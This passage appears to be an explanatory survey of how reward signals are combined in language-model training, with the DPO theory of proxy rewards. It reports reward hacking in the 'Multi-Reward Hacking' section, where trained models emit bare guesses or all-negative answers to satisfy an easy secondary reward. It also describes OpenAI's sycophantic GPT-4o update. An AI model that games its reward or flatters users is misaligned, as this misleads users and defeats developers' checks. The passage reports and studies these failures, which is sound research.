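Developers who do use a weighted sum need weights from somewhere. OpenAI's researchers fitted theirs to examples that their behaviour policy had already ranked, while the CogEvol team fixed two numbers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a formula that needs no further training. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values:

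w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ exp(−H_j/τ)

Here H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings, and τ, set to 2 by default, controls how much more weight low-entropy rules get. A rule that uses five possible ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90 percent of responses the same rating and the other 10 percent a different one has an entropy of 0.33, so it gets about 1.9 times as much weight.

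The researchers chose this formula after a language model had rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with the human preference, with a correlation of −0.93. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a separate output for each rule and compared ways of combining the outputs on RewardBench's safety questions. Equal weights scored 85.5, weights chosen by a small trained network 86.0, and ENCORE 88.5. Most of the gain came from one of the five question sets, where accuracy rose from 79 to 92 percent. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1, random weights 80.6 and equal weights 77.7.

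A correlation across ten rules is weak evidence for a general principle. A rule that accurately sorts responses into five equally common grades is very informative, even though it has the highest possible entropy. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it defines a maximally entropic rule as one that rates correct responses no higher than incorrect ones. Low entropy also doesn't make a rule important. The experiments measured how well the weighted reward ranks existing pairs, not how a policy behaves after training on it.

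### When the combination itself causes failure

Training a model on the sum of two sensible rewards can make it worse at its main task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness correctly answered 4 in 205 tokens. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only "1" in the answer template, which met the length limit but was incorrect.

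This happens because one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Suppose a full attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30 percent of the time and is always too long. If the combined reward is the average of the correctness and length rewards, the attempt earns 0.5 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, which averages 0.15. A bare guess is short, so it always earns at least 0.5. The researchers proved that in a simplified setting, with two yes-or-no rewards and three possible actions, GRPO ends up always choosing the easy behaviour, even if the model starts out favouring the hard one. The result holds for any combined reward that treats the two rewards alike, never falls when either is earned, and is higher when one is earned than when neither is.

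The experiments also included a deliberately faulty second reward, given for any negative final answer. Only about 5 percent of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Solved" is the share of test problems that the model got right at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length, tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
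|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 63% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 22% | 9 | 4% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21% | 9 | 62% | 4% |
| Lower of the two | 22% | 9 | 5% | 76% |
| Each standardised, then added | 22% | 9 | 2% | 100% |
| Second reward only if correct | 58% | 175 | 63% | 4% |

Giving the second reward a weight of only 0.1 prevented the collapse in one case but not the other. With the same weight, a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gave nearly 100 percent negative answers. GRPO's standardisation partly explains this. In a group of eight responses where none are correct and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.1 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Standardisation is not the only cause, since a variant of GRPO without that division also collapsed under equal weights.

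Using the lower of the correctness and brevity scores as the reward encourages guessing, even though requiring a response to satisfy both seems safer. A long, correct solution gets no reward, so a lucky short guess becomes the easiest way to get any.

The remedy in the last row is a veto, which gives a response credit for the second reward only if it satisfies a chosen primary reward, which the researchers call the anchor. In their main setting, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a correct but long one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1. The Qwen model's responses were 44 percent shorter than with a reward for correctness alone, but it solved about 5 percentage points fewer problems. A similar test on programming rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Adding the two rewards together cut the share of problems solved from 59 to 11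 percent, while the veto kept it at 58.

To choose the anchor without knowing in advance which reward to trust, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They picked the reward whose copy had moved least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that the starting model almost never writes shortcuts such as a bare answer, so learning one moves the model a long way. This method chose correctness in every setting they tested, though they acknowledge that small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

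These second rewards were artificial, and a correct response could not earn some of them, so the results don't show how often ordinary training runs fail this way. A length target is a realistic addition, though, and it was enough to cause a collapse. The veto also requires a primary reward that deserves priority, such as the answer check in mathematics. For the headphone question, the shop could give zero reward to any response that breaks a written condition, which would rule out B however highly the judge scored it. If the condition or its checker were wrong, a good response could get zero reward regardless of its other scores.

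### Using one signal to label data for another

Developers can also combine signals earlier, by using one to label the data from which another learns. Peng and Qi's team used RewardAgent to label preference pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The model did better on several benchmarks than when it was trained on labels from the underlying reward model. Yang and colleagues describe having several reward models vote on each preference to make the label more reliable. Labelling in advance suits slow checks, such as a web search or a long written verdict, because they run once per pair instead of once for every response during training.

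The disadvantage is that the second model may learn the first one's standard imperfectly. Mu and colleagues gave this as a reason for adding their rule score directly to the reward instead of using the rules to label data for the reward model. If the shop labels pairs using its rule against false refund promises, the reward model learns from those examples what such promises look like and may miss one with unusual wording. A checker that runs during training applies the rule itself to every new response.

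Developers can also use checks to filter examples. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built a set of 14,169 worked examples in which a model answers questions about videos, and kept only those whose final answer matched the known one. A program compared answers that had a fixed structure. For other free-form answers, a language model had to judge the two answers equivalent with a reported confidence of at least 0.90.

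### What developers' own reports describe

Earlier reports show how the mixture of signals has changed. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 centres on a reward model trained on human comparisons. Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, used the highest-scoring one for further fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes rewards for general tasks from rules, a language model that grades responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on preferences. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes programmatic checks for verifiable tasks. For other tasks, the model compares its own responses against rubrics. According to its 2025 report on Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI combined checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions with an LLM judge for general chat.

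Reports from 2026 mostly keep this division between tasks a program can check and tasks it can't. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses simple rules and test cases for the tasks a program can check. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes yes-or-no rewards for mathematics, science, code and problems solved with tools, but the verdict may come from a judge model as well as from a program, depending on the source of the problem. JetBrains rewarded its coding model only on prompts with an unambiguous check and used no reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that noise from a fitted reward model could otherwise dominate training.

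Developers disagree more about open-ended tasks. DeepSeek has dropped the fitted reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, it writes rubrics for these tasks, and the policy itself acts as a generative reward model that scores responses against them. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports that this method needs few human labels and gives very robust scores, but because the policy and the judge are the same network, they can share a mistake.

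Zhipu AI combines all three kinds of signal for open-ended tasks to offset the weaknesses of each. Its report describes rules as precise but limited to what someone can write as a fixed condition. Fitted reward models give steady scores with little compute, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more. Zhipu AI treats correctness, which includes following instructions and avoiding factual errors, as a prerequisite for empathy and style, reasoning that a polished response with a false claim can mislead. It also adds human-written responses to training, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic.

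According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model from the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in the stage that trains on preferences, with a penalty on reasoning to save tokens. In a later stage, which trained the model to use external tools, longer training kept raising the share of each task's requirements that the model covered. The official benchmark score stopped improving, however, because it counts a task only when that share is above a threshold.

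#### Combining across stages and models

Developers can use different signals in separate training stages instead of combining them in one formula. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning. The first trains on all the checkable tasks together, except for long software-engineering tasks, which have the second stage to themselves because each attempt takes so long. The third trains on human preferences. An earlier overview, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), explains why NVIDIA mixes tasks within a stage. The company found this more stable and less prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) than training on one task after another, which often made the model worse at skills it had already learned.

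DeepSeek now merges models instead of rewards. It first trains specialist models, each with rewards suited to one domain, then trains a single student to imitate more than ten of them. The student writes its own responses, and training minimises

Σ w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

where π is the student, π_i is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. Nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics reward equal one point of writing reward, because the student learns from the specialists' token probabilities and never sees their rewards. The weights return in another form, however, and an error that a specialist learned from its reward can pass to the student. Nemotron 3.5 Super also finishes with a student that learns from several specialists, and GLM-5 ends with a similar stage to recover skills lost along the way.

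DeepSeek says that imitation avoids the loss of performance common when one run mixes many rewards, while NVIDIA reported good results from such mixing. The two companies used different models, data and tasks, so their reports can't show which approach is better. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes show what a whole mixture of datasets adds, but not what each dataset contributes. In its experiments, training on one dataset at a time sometimes improved results on tasks very different from the training task. For example, training on questions about PDF documents raised the score on an office automation benchmark by 8 points.

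The reports also leave out numbers an outsider would need to reconstruct the reward. Zhipu AI describes its blend without giving a formula or weights. DeepSeek says a specialist's weight usually depends on its importance, but doesn't list the weights with the formula.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

*Rule Based Rewards* still gives OpenAI's clearest published formula for a combined reward, though its behaviour policy was a simplified example. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a fuller account of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. In deliberative alignment, a method for its reasoning models that OpenAI described the same year, a judge model that can read the relevant safety rules helps supply the reward.

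In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses according to a list of written principles, and its choices become training data for a reward model. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

The companies' published constitutions and specifications describe the standard they aim for and, in outline, how they use it in training. They don't give the current weight of each signal, the share of prompts it scores, or how often the judges are wrong, so a reader can't work out from them how much reward a particular response would have earned.

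### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a rare look at a production reward after an update went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

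*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on May 2, explains that the company trains on several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Among other things, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly, because user ratings can favour agreeable responses. Other changes, such as fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy.

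The weight given to a secondary signal can change which reply earns the higher reward. In an invented example, a user describes a reckless business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the user-rating signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.4. If the weight rises to 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.5, although the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

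OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on users' immediate reactions, much as the new reward did. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

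OpenAI said in a post that it would add evaluations for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would invite volunteers to try some updates before release, and would let problems with a model's behaviour, including its honesty and personality, block a launch even when the measured results looked good. The post did not disclose the weight of the user-rating signal.

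## Why theory puts a proxy in place of the true reward

OpenAI found out that its April 2025 reward was flawed only after releasing the model trained with it. Theoretical papers on preference training instead begin by assuming that a true reward r* exists. They then describe the training method mathematically and work out how close the trained policy comes to the best possible one. Because nobody can observe r*, these papers also use a proxy for it, but they do so for two different reasons.

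### A stand-in or an estimate

Some papers use a proxy because people can't supply a fresh judgment at every training step. They use a good reward model instead and treat its judgments as correct. Other papers treat the reward model as an estimate of the true reward, r*, made from limited data by a network of limited size, and calculate how much harm its errors do. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the reward model both ways, first as a "stand-in for the true reward function", meaning actual human feedback, and later as an imperfect proxy for that feedback, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text.

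Papers that set the error aside usually give a practical reason. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a recipe for online training, in which the policy keeps writing new responses that need labels. Ideally, a representative group of people would label them, but "human feedback is extremely expensive in practice". The team therefore trained a reward model on a diverse set of public preference data and used it to label the responses. They conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them.

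The more theoretical papers explain less about why they use a proxy. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, assume an oracle that returns the true reward because their work "does not involve learning the reward model". In their experiments, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the oracle. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, use an existing reward model to imitate labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which makes their experiments "cleaner and more controllable". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large generative reward model as its gold standard and states that the target is the ordering implied by a dataset, not a human judgment on demand.

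These justifications are based on cost, broad data and experimental control, not on production systems that combine broad data with written rules and LLM judges. Ackermann and colleagues group all three signals as proxy rewards, but their paper is about how training exploits errors in these proxies. Whether a combined production reward would still justify the assumption depends on what the theory requires of a reward, which DPO illustrates well.

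### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Developers can't compute Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute. Call it the implied reward of the policy π:

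r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Putting the implied reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r))

The developer can now adjust the policy directly until its implied rewards predict the labels.

In the broken tablet example, suppose the reference policy gives reply A 80 percent of the time and reply B 20 percent, and β = 1. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implied rewards are 0 and the predicted preference for B is 50 percent. If 73.1 percent of annotators prefer B, the average loss is lowest when B's implied reward is 1 point higher than A's. The policy then gives B 40 percent of the time, as it would if it were trained on fitted scores of 1 for A and 2 for B.

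DPO removes the separate reward model but still has a proxy reward, which is stored in the policy's own probabilities. If the annotators don't know the shop's terms, DPO learns to promise refunds just as the method with a separate reward model does.

In this example most annotators prefer B, yet the trained policy still gives A 60 percent of the time because the reference policy favoured A so strongly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches the longer method only if the optimal policy prefers the responses that people prefer, a condition they say often fails. When it fails, DPO optimises improvement relative to the reference policy, and its loss can fall while the policy still favours the response people rejected. In the example, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 while the policy still favours A. The two methods agree there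 only because nothing limits what either can represent.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering the DPO loss raises the expected reward. But it lists DPO's ability to use responses from any source, including other models, as an advantage.

### How fast DPO fits the reward behind its labels

Shi, Zhou and Du take the labeller's reward r as exact and ask how quickly DPO's implied reward approaches it. Their setting is heavily simplified. There is a finite set of responses, each with its own adjustable parameter, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every training step uses the exact gradient, as if the developer had unlimited labels. For two responses y and y′, the error is the gap between their rewards minus the gap between their implied rewards:

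δ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)]

If training samples both responses uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T for every pair. This is linear convergence, meaning that the error bound shrinks by the same factor at each step.

Uniform sampling is slow because the gradient measures an error in preference probabilities, whereas δ is an error in rewards. The logistic function that connects them is steepest for evenly matched responses, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens as the reward gap grows, to a slope of 0.197 at a gap of 1. The same reward error therefore produces a smaller correction for an unequal pair, so no single step size suits every pair.

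The remedy is to sample unequal pairs more often, in proportion to one over the slope. For a gap of g, that is

1/σ′(g) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g)

A mixture of two kinds of pairs produces these proportions. Some pairs come from uniform sampling. In the others, the sampler draws one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r). A pair with the largest possible gap gets only 27 percent more weight than an evenly matched pair, but with the right step size this adjustment cancels the leading part of the error. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the previous error, which is called quadratic convergence, and the bound falls to 0.5^(2^T − 1).

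This sampler requires r, which is unknown, so Shi, Zhou and Du replace r with the policy's implied reward. The implied reward starts at zero for every response, so the sampler starts out uniform and improves as the policy does. The bound becomes 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is slightly worse, but convergence is still quadratic.

| Steps | Uniform sampling | Guided by the reward | Guided by the implied reward |
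|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000002 |

The uniform sampler would need 41 steps to match the fifth entry in the reward-guided column. The paper also constructs a case with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly, so its slowness isn't only a weakness of the proof.

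With noisy gradients, both guided samplers reduce the typical error to at most 14 times the noise scale if the noise is small and the one guided by the implied reward discards some extreme pairs. The paper has no matching guarantee for uniform sampling.

A language model can't have a separate parameter for every text it might write. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to real models by analysing linear softmax policies, in which responses share parameters. Shi, Zhou and Du test a practical version of their sampler on language models. The sampler draws some pairs of responses from the current policy and others from mixtures of the current and reference policies. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the resulting policy beat the reference policy on 80.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 78.3 percent for plain on-policy sampling,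 which draws both responses from the current policy, and 73.3 percent for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, the lead over plain on-policy sampling was under one point, less than the variation between training runs.

The same reward model labelled the training pairs and determined the wins, so these figures measure how well each policy learned that model's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that such scores aren't enough and that they lacked the resources for public benchmarks.

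Careful selection may help less in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen for uncertain prompts and large gaps in implied reward. The chosen pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The selection rule differs from the sampler above, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that convergence in the simplified setting is a poor guide to savings in a real one.

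### Whether a good production reward justifies the assumption

The convergence theorems assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some fixed score r, but not that the labels are correct. If the uninformed annotators' choices fit that model, DPO converges as quickly to a policy that promises refunds as it would to an honest one. A proxy is therefore an adequate substitute for the true reward in an analysis of how fast training fits its labels.

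Production rewards may not meet even this requirement. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score can produce those verdicts. An LLM judge whose choice depends on the order of the responses is reacting to something that no score for the responses includes. The difference between two weighted sums of a reward model's score, a rule score and a judge's mark also isn't anyone's log-odds of preferring one response to the other. Shi, Zhou and Du avoid the problem by multiplying the difference between two reward-model scores by a constant and applying the logistic function to get the label probability.

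Conclusions about quality also require the proxy r to be close to the true reward r*. Suppose that, after adding a suitable constant for each prompt, r differs from r* by at most ε for every response. A policy's value is its average reward minus the KL penalty, so its value under r is within ε of its value under r*. The policy trained on r maximizes value under r, so it scores at least as high there as the ideal policy does. Replacing r with r* changes each policy's value by at most ε, so the trained policy's true value is at most 2ε below the ideal policy's.

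This argument needs a limit on the error for every response the policy might produce. Broad data, written rules and judges only lower the error on responses that somebody collected, described or thought to forbid. A reward model that ranks 95 percent of benchmark pairs correctly can be badly wrong about a kind of response that the benchmark lacks. OpenAI's April 2025 reward was flawed even though it combined several signals. Combining signals makes it more reasonable to treat the reward as true on familiar responses, but it doesn't establish the theory's assumption.

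Setting the error aside also hides how repeated training can magnify it. Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO in rounds, with each round's policy becoming the next round's reference policy. In their model the right answer is a linear function of the input, the policy adds random noise to its own linear prediction, and the reward is minus the squared error. After t rounds, the distance between the policy's weights and the correct ones has shrunk by a factor of

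β / (β + 2tσ₀²)

where σ₀² is the variance of the starting policy's noise. With β and σ₀² both equal to 1, a third of the distance remains after one round and about a twentieth after ten.

Training gets all the way to the right answer because each round removes part of the restraint that the original reference policy imposed. The exact solution shows that this restraint weakens for any reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so t rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by t. This is an improvement if r is the true reward, but if r is the fitted model that prefers the false refund promise, ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1, and the shop's policy ends up making the promise almost every time.

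Oh and colleagues directly tested whether a proxy judge can safely stand in for the truth. They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, using several judges, and measured each policy's win rate against its starting point and its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak judge, policies trained for harmlessness often won more than 90 percent of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. The win rates didn't reveal this drop because they came from the same judge used in training.

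Stronger judges led to smaller losses in accuracy. With a recent Skywork reward model, accuracy fell less and win rates were mostly between 50 and 60 percent. But the quality of the judge alone did not remove the risk. With Beaver, a safety judge with 7 billion parameters, one small Gemma model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy, and results varied enormously between runs. Benchmark accuracy isn't the true reward for harmlessness, since a policy could become safer while getting worse at multiple-choice questions. Still, a drop this large shows that the judge's score left out something important, and the researchers also found text that had plainly collapsed.

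### When the error is the subject

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the proxy's error. It compares DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it. Neither method has access to the true reward r* during training, but the analysis can use r* to evaluate each trained policy, again counting the KL penalty.

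The paper first assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Any remaining error then comes from misspecification, which means that no setting of a network's parameters can represent its target. The reward model may be unable to represent r*, the policy may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or both. Much earlier theory assumed that both networks could represent their targets.

An invented example shows how the cases differ. A customer asks where to send a broken tablet, and there are three possible replies. The true reward is 1 for giving the right address, −5 for giving a wrong address, and 0 for telling the customer to phone the shop. The reference policy produces each reply a third of the time, β is 1, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A weak reward model can't distinguish the two addresses, so it must give them the same score. A weak policy hasn't memorised the right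 address, so it must produce both with the same probability.

The first two columns of the table show whether each network can tell the addresses apart. The remaining columns show the share of replies with the right address, the share with the wrong address, and the value under the true reward.

| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage: right, wrong | Value | DPO: right, wrong | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
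| Yes | Yes | 73%, 0.2% | 0.22 | 73%, 0.2% | 0.22 |
| Yes | No | 11%, 11% | −0.86 | 27%, 27% | −1.11 |
| No | Yes | 27%, 27% | −1.11 | 73%, 0.2% | 0.22 |
| No | No | 27%, 27% | −1.11 | 27%, 27% | −1.11 |

If both networks are strong enough, the two methods reach the ideal policy. This is the case in which DPO's derivation fully holds.

If only the policy is weak, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. In the example, the reward model scores one address at 1 and the other at −5, so giving an address at random earns −2 on average, and the policy learns to recommend phoning. DPO doesn't use that average. It fits the policy to how often annotators prefer an address to the advice to phone, which is 73 percent of the time for the right address and 0.7 percent for the wrong one. The average of these, 37 percent, corresponds to a reward only 0.54 below that of the advice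 to phone. Percentages can't go below zero, so they understate how bad the wrong address is. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that sampling fresh pairs during training can't always bring DPO level with two-stage training, even with a sophisticated sampler.

When the reward model is weak but the policy is not, DPO does at least as well as training the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model gives both addresses the same score, so training on those scores cannot recover the difference between them. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, and the policy can tell the addresses apart.

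If both networks are weak in exactly the same way, the two methods give the same result, as in the last row. Online DPO can then do better than both in some cases. Two-stage training fits its reward model once, to responses from the reference policy, whereas online DPO keeps collecting labels on responses the current policy is likely to produce and can use its limited capacity on those. If the two networks are weak in different ways, either of the two methods can do better, even when one network can represent everything the other can.

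Two-stage training finds the best policy for its fitted reward, and the DPO policy is the best one for its own implied reward. Comparing the methods therefore means asking which of these two proxies is closer to r* where it matters.

Shi, Song and colleagues expect the weak-policy case to be common because a policy has the harder job. A reward model only has to score a finished reply. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each token it has to reflect how good the finished reply is likely to be. When the reply reaches "Send it to", the right probability for the next word depends on how the reference policy would go on. For a token that doesn't end the response, the quantity that the policy must represent is

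q*(token) = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)]

where E averages over the reference policy's choices of next token. At the last token, q* equals the true reward. The policy's target thus mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy, at every position. This fits the way InstructGPT's developers could train a policy with 175 billion parameters on a reward model with 6 billion.

### Learning from limited data

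The same entanglement can make DPO need more labels, even if both networks could represent their targets exactly. Shi, Song and colleagues show this with a task in which each response has two tokens. The model describes the first token by d features, but only k of them affect the true reward. For instance, a network might track a thousand properties of a text while people's preferences depend on only fifty.

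Reward model training can exploit this sparsity by searching for a solution that uses few features. In DPO, the weights for the first token must also account for what the reference policy would generate next, which generally involves all d features. Those weights are therefore generally not sparse, even though the reward is.

The paper measures error as the average squared difference between true and estimated reward gaps over n labelled pairs. The table gives the order of each bound and its value for d = 1,000, k = 50 and n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

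| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at most k features | k log d / n | 0.00035 |
| Reward model, efficient method | √(k log d / n) | 0.019 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.001 |

The first bound is about a third of the DPO bound, and the advantage grows as k shrinks relative to d. For DPO, ordinary fitting achieves an error of order d/n, and no estimator for the DPO model can improve on that order when n is at least of order d².

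However, these theorems don't prove that the advantage holds for a computationally efficient method. Achieving the first bound means limiting the number of features directly, which can require searching through a huge number of combinations. The efficient method instead penalises the total size of the weights, and its bound shrinks more slowly with n. For datasets large enough for the lower limit on DPO to apply, the efficient method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's, though the method may still do better in practice.

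The benefit also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi, Song and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of its features. With 1,000 features, k log d is then roughly 0.3 to 0.5 times d, a useful but moderate saving. The proof fixes the weights for the second token in advance and doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens, although the researchers argue that the same intuition applies.

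### Experiments with a known truth

To test the theory, the researchers needed a setting where they could compute r*. They used GPT-2-large, an old model with 774 million parameters, as the policy and treated an existing harmlessness reward model of the same type as the ground truth. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

They created the four cases by restricting what each network could learn. The strong reward model was the ground-truth model itself. For the weak one, they trained only the last block of layers and the final output. They trained all the layers of the strong policy and froze the first half of the weak policy's layers.

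The outcomes matched the theory. Two-stage training beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was weak, but lost when the reward model was weak and the policy was strong. It also lost when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to their reward model being more limited than their policy. When both were strong, scaling up the true reward favoured two-stage training, as the theory predicts, because online DPO's objective only approximates the value and gets less accurate as rewards grow.

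A separate experiment compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implied reward, using between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. The ordinary model was more accurate, and its lead was larger with fewer pairs. The result is in the direction the sparse-reward theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that sparsity was the cause.

The tests use a small gold reward model as the truth, so they can't show how the methods compare on people's own judgments of harm. No real developer could reproduce the strong-reward condition, because it amounts to training on r* itself. Shi, Song and colleagues point to larger published studies that fit the pattern, including one by Ivison and colleagues (2024), in which two-stage training with a good reward model beat DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, DPO beat training on a reward model that Shi, Song and colleagues consider fairly weak. The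 theory explains both results after the fact, but to use it in advance, a developer would have to know which network is more limited.

### What the data must cover

Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not constrain how a policy distributes probability among responses outside the data. If a policy minimises the loss, one can scale the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and give the remaining probability to any other responses, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

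Suppose the preference pairs compare only reply A, which offers the repair, and reply B, which promises the refund. The reference policy gives A 79 percent of the time, B 20 percent, and 1 percent of the time a reply C that promises a refund and a free new tablet. With β = 1 and the earlier labels, the loss is lowest when the policy produces B about 0.69 times as often as A. A policy that produces A, B and C in shares of 58, 40 and 2 percent meets this condition, and so does one that produces them in shares of 6, 4 and 90 percent.

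Two-stage training has more protection, because its KL penalty applies to every response the policy produces and so discourages a shift to rare ones. The DPO loss on its own has no penalty for responses missing from the data. In two-stage training, if the reward model scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at 2, C's share is 2 percent. If it overrates C by 3 points, scoring it 5, the share rises to 29 percent. That is a serious failure, but C would need a score of about 8 to reach 90 percent.

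In an idealised policy with a separate parameter for each response, DPO training would leave the parameter for C unchanged. Real language models share parameters among all their responses, so a change meant for one response also affects others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as did one of similar meaning. When they trained on many pairs at once, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Other researchers have also reported this effect, called likelihood displacement. Often the rejected responses become less likely too. Since probabilities must add up to one, other text then becomes more likely, and that text may not be in the data.

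Shi, Zhou and Du prove that the value a trained policy loses compared with the ideal policy is at most the average error δ over pairs in which one response comes from each policy. Errors in the proxy therefore cause no loss, however large they are, if they concern responses that neither policy would produce. But the proxy needs to be accurate on good responses that the reference policy may rarely give, and on whatever responses training has made common.

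Theorists call this requirement coverage. They often measure it as the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its frequency in the data. If that ratio is at most C, the policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the data. Suppose one type of response makes up a thousandth of the data and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. This adds only 0.005 to the average error on the data, so it would barely show up in validation. If training makes that type half of all responses, a ratio of 500, the same overrating adds 2.5 points to the policy's average error.

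A fixed dataset can't guarantee a low ratio, since nobody knows in advance how training will change the policy. Online methods address this by labelling the policy's new responses as they appear. According to Shi, Zhou and Du, work by Song and colleagues (2024) shows that offline DPO and online reinforcement learning need different degrees of coverage. Shi, Song and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that online versions of DPO work under milder conditions. Huang and colleagues (2025) use coverage to study whether an imperfect reward model can still make training more efficient. Kim and colleagues recommend adding better responses to the data in each round. In their experiment, a model trained through two rounds of improvement beat one trained on the original data in 58.6 percent of comparisons.

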